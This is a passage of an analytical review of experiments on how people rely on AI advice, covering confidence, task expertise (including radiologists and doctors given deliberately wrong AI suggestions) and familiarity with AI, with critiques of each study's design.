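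Confidence tracks accuracy much better in some tasks than in others. Cohen and colleagues' students got only 37% of the puzzles right before they saw the AI's answer, but their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), an assessment of workplace decision-making, people's average confidence was 61.5% and their accuracy 47.5%, and the gap was widest when the AI had given wrong advice with high confidence. Confidence was more informative in a face-matching study by Kokje and colleagues, who asked participants how sure they were of their decision after the AI had contradicted them. Participants who had rightly rejected wrong advice were more confident than those who had wrongly accepted or rejected advice. But those who had rightly accepted the AI's correction were no more confident than those who had made an error, so they could not have used their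 confidence to judge whether switching was right.

People who overrate themselves can be expected to reject advice that would have helped them. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested this in *Knowing About Knowing* with 249 people and difficult logic questions. Participants answered each four-option question before and after seeing the AI's advice. After six questions, four of which the AI had answered correctly, they estimated how many of their own final answers were correct. The researchers sorted them into three groups by comparing this estimate with their actual score.

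| | Underestimated themselves | Estimated accurately | Overestimated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after a disagreement | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Took right advice when their own answer was wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated themselves switched their answers much less often and failed to follow most of the correct advice. The researchers connect this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the idea that people who are poor at a task also lack the skill to see how poor they are.

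However, this comparison is flawed because the grouping depends on the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose two people each get two of the six questions right alone, and both believe they finished with four. One accepts the AI's correct advice on two questions, finishes with four, and goes into the accurate group. The other rejects that advice, finishes with two, and goes into the group that overestimates. They were equally self-confident, and were grouped differently only because one rejected good advice. Some of the difference between the groups would therefore appear even if self-confidence had no effect on reliance. The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt that self-confidence explains the whole difference. If people in the overestimating group had simply been stubborn, they should have often kept their right answers, but they did so least often of all the groups.

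The same experiment offers a better test of whether overconfidence causes poor reliance, because He, Kuiper and Gadiraju randomly assigned half of the participants to a tutorial. These participants answered four more questions, then saw the correct answers and explanations of why any wrong choices failed. Those who had misjudged themselves in the first round then estimated their scores more accurately, and their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But on the final six questions, the tutorial group did not differ significantly from the other participants in accuracy or in how they used the advice. This suggests that overconfidence was not the main cause of poor reliance, because if it were, a correction of this size should have helped.

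The researchers suggest that two opposite effects cancelled out. After the tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves improved from 46% to 51% correct, which was not a statistically significant change, while people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. The tutorial may have convinced the second group that they were better than the AI. But chance may explain much of the change. With only six questions, a few lucky answers can put someone in the underestimating group, and that luck seldom lasts for another six. Likewise, people who began with an unlucky score would tend to improve. The random comparison avoids this problem, and it gives little support to the idea that correcting people's opinion of themselves is enough to improve how they use advice.

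### How advice changes people's confidence

The chess players' loss of confidence shows that the assistant also influences the person. Colombatto and colleagues tested this in a second study, in which 300 participants each planned four events. This time people could not choose whether to have advice. A randomly chosen group received the AI's advice for the second and third events, and the others planned all four alone.

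The paper's results support a narrower claim than its conclusion that receiving advice raises people's confidence in themselves. On average, people who received advice were no more confident in their planning afterwards than people who did not. However, their confidence afterwards followed their confidence beforehand less closely. People who started with little confidence ended slightly more confident if they got advice, and people who started with a lot ended slightly less confident. The shift was about a tenth of a standard deviation for someone whose initial confidence was one standard deviation from the average, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). By the fourth event, which everyone planned alone, no difference in self-confidence remained between the groups.

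Advice had a clearer effect on people's confidence in the AI, which ended higher in the group that received advice. People were assigned to groups at random, so the advice itself must have caused the difference. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because people without advice had to imagine what using the AI would have been like.

In the first study, people chose whether to get advice, and those who declined it finished more confident in themselves than those who asked for it. This probably reflected the kind of person who turns down help rather than an effect of working alone, because the difference disappeared when the researchers randomly assigned who worked alone.

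In the planning studies, advice also led people to make errors of omission, and self-confidence did little to prevent this. The researchers had secretly deleted important steps from the AI's plans. In the second study, participants who saw the advice included 17.9% of these steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for those who didn't. More self-confident people included more of the deleted steps, but the advice harmed them no less than others. However, participants with advice covered more of the steps in a model plan (55.5%, compared with 43.5% without advice).

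An assistant can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Cohen and colleagues showed student participants the AI's answer to a puzzle and then an explanation of that answer. The answer alone raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% and left confidence almost unchanged. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but accuracy did not improve (48.8%). Because all the students saw the explanation last, some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the same puzzle a third time.

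Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence*, found that people became more confident in their own ability at a creative task after seeing work they believed a generative AI had made than after seeing work they believed another person had made. They explain this by social comparison: people judge their abilities partly by looking at others who do the same thing, and now treat AI as one of those others.

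Many assistants display a confidence level with each answer, and people's confidence in themselves may move towards it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict from details such as age, education and occupation whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each on a slider from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they entered their own prediction before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average stated confidence was also about 80%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

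During the middle stage, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's 80%, and it stayed closer in the last stage, when the AI was gone. Confidence rose among some participants who had been less confident than the AI and fell among some who had been more confident. Their accuracy did not change over the three stages, so they were not simply growing surer as they learned the task. The shift was similar whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

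This is suggestive, but the experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, and every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence. The ratings might have drifted even without an AI, because practice may change how people use a slider. People who start with unusually high or low ratings also tend to give more ordinary ones later, which would make some ratings rise and others fall. To show that the AI's stated confidence caused the drift, researchers would have to assign some people an AI that shows 65% confidence and others one that shows 95%, and see whether the two groups' confidence moved in different directions.

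Li and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants learned after each prediction if they had been right. This feedback weakened the drift of participants' confidence toward the AI's. Without feedback, participants' confidence was still closer to the AI's in the last stage than at the start, while with feedback the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. This part of the result is causal, and it makes sense, because someone who keeps seeing that they are wrong on a third of their predictions has a reason not to claim 80% confidence.

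The drift towards 80% made most participants' confidence a poorer match for their accuracy. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% made them more overconfident. At the start, more confident participants had been slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. In the later stages the correlation was close to zero, so confidence no longer indicated who was good at the task.

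In this way, an assistant that states its confidence honestly could lead people to reject its advice. If a person who is right 64% of the time knows this, and an assistant that is right 80% of the time disagrees, the switching rule gives a 69% chance that the assistant is right. If the person has come to believe that they are also right 80% of the time, the same rule gives 50%, and they have no reason to switch. Among the 90 participants who had the AI as an advisor, those whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely rejected right advice more often. They also followed wrong advice less often, but their final decisions were less accurate overall. These are correlations between people, so they can't show that the drift in confidence caused people to reject right advice.

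## Familiarity with the task, from novices to experienced professionals

Someone who has organised twenty staff retreats will probably feel confident in their own plan, and may also notice a missing step that a beginner would overlook. Either could make them less likely to follow wrong advice from an assistant, but only the confidence would also lead them to reject good advice.

### Feeling familiar, having practice and being skilled

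Researchers use "familiarity" and "expertise" to mean three things. Some ask people how well they know a task, which measures how familiar it feels to them. Others record practice, such as years in a profession or whether a trainee has finished a course. A few test people's skill directly.

Practice, skill and the feeling of knowing a task often increase together, because practice usually improves skill and people usually notice when they have become good at something. But a doctor who has read X-rays for 20 years, and has seldom found out which diagnoses were wrong, may have stopped improving long ago. Somebody who has read one article about game theory may feel that they know the subject well. So even if people who say they know a task reject more advice, people who are good at it may not.

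### Two ways familiarity could change reliance

Familiarity could raise people's self-confidence. People who are surer of themselves tend to take less advice, and a general reluctance of this kind should affect right and wrong advice alike. Familiarity could also make people better at detecting errors, which should lower their reliance on wrong advice only. These are the confidence route and the detection route. In this invented example, the figures apply to cases where the person and the assistant disagree:

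| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 70% | 50% |
| Expert who is only more confident | 50% | 30% |
| Expert who is only better at detecting errors | 70% | 30% |

An experimenter who gave only wrong advice would see reliance fall from 50% to 30% in both experts. The experimenter would also need to give correct advice to tell which route caused the fall.

Comparing novices with professionals requires a record of what people would have answered alone, because skill changes the results even when it has no effect on reliance. Suppose two doctors each give up a right answer half the time when an assistant contradicts it. When the advice is wrong, a doctor who is right 80% of the time alone falls to 40%, and one who is right 40% of the time alone falls to 20%. The more skilled doctor looks harder to mislead, although both gave up right answers at the same rate.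 When the advice is right, equal results can hide a difference in reliance. Both doctors could reach 85%, but the more skilled doctor would have accepted a quarter of the corrections they needed, and the less skilled doctor three quarters.

### The Dining Guru

Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, measured both how familiar people felt with a task and how skilled they were at it. They had 529 online workers play a game with help from an assistant called the Dining Guru. In the game, three diners eat out together many times, each ordering a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster, and split each bill equally. Lobster always earns a player more points in the current round, because the other two share its cost. If both companions order hotdogs, a hotdog earns 20 points and a lobster 24. But if all three order lobster, each earns only 13.33.

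The two companions were programs that tended to copy the player's previous order. Sometimes they instead ordered lobster after the player ordered a hotdog, or a hotdog after the player ordered lobster, and the player had to work out how often they did each. Participants played three games of 55 to 60 rounds. The companions' behavior changed between games, so that lobster was the better order in the first and third games and hotdog was better in the second.

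Players could move the mouse over the Guru to see which dish it recommended. The Guru estimated the companions' habits from their past orders and calculated which dish would earn more. The researchers randomly gave each player one of three versions, with estimates that were accurate, wrong by up to 25 percentage points, or wrong by up to 50 points. The errors in the last version made its recommendation flip almost every round. Always following the Guru would have led to the best choice 78%, 68% and 60% of the time, respectively. Players made the best choice 59% of the time, even with the Guru available, so the average player would have done no worse by copying the least accurate version.

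Before the game, players rated how familiar they were with the Diner's Dilemma and similar games. After a training session, they took an 11-question test on the prices, the points and what was best to order in various situations. During the second game, the researchers hid the screen and asked players to estimate their own and their companions' habits, to measure how aware they were of what was happening.

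Players who felt more familiar with such games scored lower on the test, by about 0.30 standard deviations for each standard deviation of felt familiarity. They also followed the Guru less (by 0.29 standard deviations) and opened it less often, yet they reported trusting it more (by 0.24). Test scores had no direct link with following the advice. However, players with higher scores were more aware of their companions' habits, and more aware players followed the Guru slightly more, perhaps because they could see that its recommendations made sense. Felt familiarity did not predict awareness after controlling for test scores.

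Schaffer and colleagues suggest that the self-described experts thought the Guru was good but believed they could do better. Careless answering is another possible explanation. Someone who ticks high numbers without much thought would claim to know obscure games and to trust the Guru, then do badly on the test and seldom open the Guru. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but they deliberately kept other inattentive participants.

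Half of the players also saw a bar chart of each dish's expected points, which explained the recommendation. With the chart, the least familiar quarter of players followed the Guru in about 40% of rounds, up from about 30% without it. The chart did not change how often the others followed the Guru, but it made the most familiar quarter less aware of their companions' habits. The researchers call this automation bias, but these players did not follow the Guru more often with the chart, so the researchers' other suggestion, that the chart overloaded them with information, fits better.

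The experiment supports the confidence route for people who feel familiar with a task. It provides little evidence about detection, because the researchers counted every match between an order and the Guru's recommendation, whether the recommendation was good or bad. Players who had to enter their own estimates of the companions' habits before the Guru would advise them followed a faulty Guru less than an accurate one, but players who received recommendations automatically did not. Having to think about the companions seems to have helped the first group notice the errors.

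### Advice from ChatGPT in 25 subjects

Few online workers have ever played a Diner's Dilemma, so they had little basis for saying how well they knew it, whereas students can judge from years of grades which subjects they are good at. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, asked 118 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, whether they felt comfortable, neutral or uncomfortable with each of eight areas, such as history and physics. The students then answered a total of 2,828 four-option questions from 25 subjects. Their sense of familiarity was a rough guide to their skill. Before any advice, they were right on 46.4% of questions in areas they were comfortable with and 37.7% in areas they were uncomfortable with.

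Students divided 100% between the four options, saw the advice, divided the 100% again and then learned the right answer. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model and was right 63.9% of the time. Zhang randomly labeled the advisor as either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert" and gave some students a written justification with each answer. The label made no significant difference.

Here the weight on advice was the share of the remaining distance to 100% that a student moved, so going from 20% to 60% on the advised answer counted as 0.5. Students gave the advice 6.1 percentage points more weight in areas they were uncomfortable with than in areas they were comfortable with (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 10.1). This is a modest effect, given an average weight of roughly a third. It shrank to 4.1 points, with borderline statistical significance, when Zhang adjusted for differences between the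 25 subjects.

Familiarity seems to have mattered mainly because it gave students firmer opinions to begin with. When Zhang accounted for how likely students had thought the advised answer was before seeing the advice, the effect of familiarity fell to 1.9 points and was no longer significant. In that analysis, students moved most when they had given the advised answer about a 40% chance, and less when they had been nearly sure it was right or wrong.

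Those firmer opinions probably lowered their scores. The model was more accurate overall than students were even in their comfortable areas, and Zhang calculates that they would have scored best with a uniform weight of 0.61. With the advice, their accuracy rose from 42.1% to 57%, still below the model's. However, the model's accuracy varied between subjects, and students often misjudged it, overestimating it in elementary mathematics and underestimating it in ten other subjects.

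Students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but mostly when they had a justification to read. A justification increased the weight they gave right advice relative to wrong advice by about 5 points. Zhang did not test whether familiarity with a subject helped students tell good advice from bad. Among students who were told that the advisor was a chatbot, those who had used one before gave its advice about 15 points more weight than those who had not.

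### Radiologists and trainees given wrong advice

Professionals offer a stronger test of skill, since a radiologist has years of training that a student or an online worker lacks. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the doctors believed it came from an AI.

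Doctors in both groups were much less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, by about 40 percentage points for radiologists and 38 points for the other doctors. Radiologists were more accurate with either kind of advice. When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of radiologists misdiagnosed both patients and 28.3% misdiagnosed neither, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other doctors. These shares imply that radiologists got about half of the wrong-advice cases right, and the other doctors about 38%.

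Gaube and colleagues call doctors who misdiagnosed both patients "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a lasting trait. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

Radiologists were better at recognising bad advice than at rejecting it. They rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Labelling advice as coming from an AI also lowered the radiologists' ratings, but not their accuracy. Wrong advice was most harmful on X-rays with abnormalities in places that doctors are known to overlook, such as behind the heart. A doctor who hasn't looked there has no reason to reject advice that doesn't mention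 the abnormality.

Experience made more difference in a study of breast X-rays, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

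| Experience | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions, but even very experienced readers who received one were wrong more often than right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review from 2026, cautions against applying the figures to hospitals because the AI was simulated.

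The researchers also did not have the radiologists read without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so part of the difference between the groups may be a difference in skill. Two groups that were right 80% and 35% of the time alone would score almost exactly the observed 45.5% and 19.8% with wrong suggestions if both gave up 43% of their right answers. A skill gap that wide seems unlikely among radiologists, so experience probably did make the very experienced readers harder to sway, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much. The nearly equal scores with right suggestions are ambiguous too. If very experienced readers would have been right more often alone, they may have reached 82% while accepting fewer of the corrections they needed.

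In a smaller study, nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*). Each radiologist read every scan once without AI and once with a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. The AI had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm in half of the scans.

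| Experience | Healthy vessels marked by the AI that readers rated "certainly not" an aneurysm: alone, then with AI | Real aneurysms found: alone, then with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63%, then 23% | 69%, then 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 60%, then 47% | 97%, then 97% |
| Very experienced | 63%, then 63% | 94%, then 97% |

The AI's false alarms made the inexperienced readers recommend a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9, while the very experienced readers recommended slightly fewer scans than they otherwise did. But the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI, because it pointed them to real aneurysms they would otherwise have missed. Each group had only three readers, so one unusual radiologist could have changed the result.

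The very experienced readers seem to have used the AI, since they took 118 seconds per scan with it and 154 without it. Their other figures could have been the same if they had ignored it, because they already found nearly all the aneurysms alone and so had almost no corrections to reject. Two of the radiologists also said that they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted that an aneurysm was there.

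The clearest evidence for the detection route comes from trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a suitable estimate and another with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw one randomly chosen version of each case.

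Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. They chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast radiology. Their accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% with right estimates to 89.3% with wrong ones.

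The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Early-stage residents gave right estimates a median rating of 4 and wrong ones a median of 3, while the advanced residents' medians were 5 and 1. Greater scepticism of advice alone would not explain this difference, because it would have lowered both ratings.

However, the task made errors unusually easy to detect. Residents read descriptions of scan findings and didn't have to find anything in an image themselves, and a large error in the estimate often contradicted the description beside it. The groups were also small, and residents who reach their fifth year may differ from beginners in ways other than training.

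Images are harder to check, especially when an AI gives a false all-clear. In a mammography experiment in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median rate of detecting cancers fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag them. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An experienced radiologist can examine and dismiss a spot that the AI wrongly flags, but has less reason to look at a cancer it misses, and knowing what cancer looks like can't help if they don't look at it.

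### Flawed diagnoses from AI models

Other experiments measure how much wrong advice reduces qualified clinicians' accuracy, but don't compare novices with experts. In one, conducted between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw an image meant to explain the prediction, the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

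This experiment measured clinicians' accuracy without advice, and the biased model's advice made them less accurate than that. The loss was about four times the gain from the standard model's advice. If clinicians received a mixture of the two models' predictions without explanations, the advice would stop helping on average once about one prediction in five came from the biased model.

Chatbots give doctors reasoning to assess as well as a prediction. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to the original recommendations.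 The other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

Three doctors scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% and the group with flawed ones 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores on the flawed cases by about 28 points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

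Medical qualifications and training in AI together were not enough to protect these doctors from the wrong advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the benefit of right advice. The trial also can't show whether a doctor with 20 years of practice would have resisted the errors better than a recent graduate.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether warnings could make doctors less likely to follow wrong advice. The design was similar, with 72 AI-trained doctors and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case. The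 researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three other language models. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result may mean that the doctors knew enough to find many of the errors but did not look for them until they saw a red light. If so, expertise protects people only when something prompts them to use it. But the traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion from three models, so they could have improved by following it without finding any errors themselves. Testing warnings that are sometimes wrong would help separate the two explanations, because doctors who use their own knowledge should keep a sound recommendation despite a red light.

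### Do experts also reject good advice?

If confidence strongly reduces professionals' reliance on advice, they should leave a lot of good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found something that looks like this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 US doctors to use either the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual reference materials or the usual materials alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and that the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

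Those doctors may have rejected good advice, or they may never have asked for it. A doctor who asks a model only about one drug interaction doesn't see the diagnosis it would give for the full case. The later trial in Pakistan avoided this problem by giving doctors ready-made recommendations, and those who received error-free ones did well. But the two trials used different cases and model versions, so the higher scores don't prove that ready-made advice was the cause.

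Earlier work by Agarwal and others found more direct evidence of underuse. Professional radiologists gave an AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also caution that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with what they already believe. The advanced residents in their study showed no sign of this, and chose the right next step in more than 90% of cases when the AI was right.

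### Which route the evidence supports

How familiarity affects reliance depends on the kind of familiarity. Feeling familiar with a task seems to affect reliance mainly through confidence. Both the Dining Guru players and Zhang's students took less advice when they felt familiar with the task, though most of them would have done better to take more. Neither experiment showed that they were better at spotting errors. The effect on Zhang's students was small, and the players' ratings may partly reflect careless answers.

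Professional training helps at least partly by making people better at detecting wrong advice. The advanced residents resisted wrong estimates while accepting right ones, so a general reluctance to take advice can't explain their results. The very experienced aneurysm readers ignored false alarms without missing more aneurysms. But these are small studies, and in the larger chest X-ray experiment wrong advice reduced specialists' accuracy as much as other doctors'. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, offers one reason why the results differ so much: people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Experienced professionals have a much larger advantage over novices when the evidence against the advice is in front of them, as in a written case or a marked blood vessel, than when they would have to search for it.

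Self-reported familiarity with the work is therefore a risky guide to how well someone will supervise an assistant. A person who feels like an expert but lacks the skill will tend to reject good advice and still miss errors in bad advice. Years of experience are a better guide, but even the very experienced mammogram readers answered wrongly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

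## Familiarity with AI, and attitudes towards it

Someone can know a lot about AI and nothing about the task. A programmer who builds image classifiers may be unable to read an X-ray, but may know that such systems fail on unusual images and so check those more carefully. Knowing AI could also make people comfortable enough to follow it too readily, and relying on it more helps only if the extra advice they follow is good. In Zhang's study, students who had used a chatbot before gave its advice more weight than those who had not. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study of 3,600 people in the US, in which those with higher AI literacy responded more to an AI's forecasts.

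### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that as people learn more about AI, their reliance on it first rises and then falls. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, and people who know a little to overrate both AI and their understanding of it, which is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted.

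To test this, they surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 from each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the US. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as tail shape. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see all of the aircraft clearly.

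In about eight rounds out of nine, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly decided whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right or wrong. They also randomly described the adviser as either having had "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or still going through it.

An index of AI background combined familiarity, experience and knowledge. Familiarity was how much people had heard or read about AI. Experience covered programming and whether people had used common applications and recognised them as AI. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions. It counted for a fifth of the index because the questions were so hard that only 25 participants got both completely right. The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI.

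| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low rate at the left of the curve as slight algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias, and the fall after it as better-judged reliance. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who corrects a mistake on good advice adds as much to the peak as one who abandons a right answer. The curve therefore shows how willing people were to change their minds, and people at the peak may have judged advice at least as well as those at either end.

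There was no correct rate of switching in this experiment. About half of the advice was wrong, so an adviser was no more accurate than chance, and anyone who could do better than guess should have kept their own answer unless they saw a reason to change it. Participants could not have known this, and they had got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, so it was reasonable for them to listen to an adviser who had supposedly trained for the job.

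The right-hand side of the curve is also less certain than the left. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve with a single bend, and their reported coefficients put its peak at an index score of about 0.42. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the fitted curve only rises over the range where most people scored. The 16% estimate is for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the coefficients give about 19%. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the median score, then fall and level off, which fits the prediction better. Still, too few participants had high scores to establish what happens at that end of the index.

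Another analysis bears on whether AI background helps people judge advice. It looked at participants who had done poorly during practice, and counted only their switches from a wrong answer to a right one or from a right answer to a wrong one. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is encouraging, but the share also depends on how often people's first answers were wrong. If 70% of someone's first answers are wrong, 70% of their switches will be improvements even if they accept advice at random.

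People with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested. The description made less difference to people with less trust. Horowitz and Kahn also report that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, but in their regressions, a higher "AI sentiment" score goes with less switching. This contradicts their claim unless a high score means a negative view.

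### West Point cadets and the public

If extensive background in AI improves people's judgement, a group that has it should follow wrong advice less often. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

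The cadets had more AI background, with an average index score of 0.41 against 0.25. About 14% of them got both quiz questions right. The researchers measured how often participants followed wrong advice in the easier rounds, where they could check the aircraft against the guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
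| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch to a right recommendation | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| All other outcomes | 45.9% | 51.7% |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the public switched to the wrong recommendation 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

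Even this understates the difference, because people can switch to a wrong answer only if they started with the right one, and the cadets probably started with the right one more often. If participants did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the public gave up roughly a third of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about a tenth.

The researchers call the 45.1% and 44.4% "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, but the numbers can't support this conclusion. The AI was right in only about half of these rounds, so 45% means that people did not switch in about nine out of ten rounds in which it was right. Many of them must already have had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. Cadets probably needed fewer corrections and may have accepted a larger share of those they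 needed, but these counts don't show whether they did.

Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the matched public switched equally often in both cases. (These rates come from the paper's text, which gives switching rates about half as high as its tables do.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets did make sensible use of what they had been told, but the descriptions were unrelated to how often the advice was right, so responding to them could not have made anybody more accurate.

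### Was it their knowledge of AI?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and exposure to AI protected them, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets' skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. Somebody who has just identified four aircraft out of five, and has learned after each one whether they were right, has better reason to stand by an answer than somebody who got half of them right. Better skill would also help the cadets notice that a recommendation didn't match the aircraft in front of them.

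The researchers tried to separate these explanations with a regression on the rounds with wrong advice. After adjustment for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following the advice were still about 0.39 times those of the public. But within the two groups, people with more AI background followed wrong advice no less often than people with less. This counts against the idea that AI background protected the cadets, although the regression fitted a straight line and could have missed a curved relationship.

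Practice scores did not predict these errors either, which counts against skill as the explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill poorly. A person who would get 65% right in the long run might easily score two or five out of five, so adjusting for this score removes only part of any difference in skill. The quiz was an even cruder measure of useful knowledge. One of its two questions asked which types of AI exist, with "Supervised, Unsupervised and Reinforcement Learning" among the choices, and knowing those terms would not help anyone see that an algorithm had mistaken one tail for another.

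The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after almost everyone had become familiar with chatbots and the facts they invent. People's expectations of an AI adviser may have changed a great deal in that time, although Kahn and colleagues rightly reply that the task itself had not, since identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. The cadets also all attended one American academy, which had selected them and was training them for military work, and they had volunteered for the survey in return for a little course credit.

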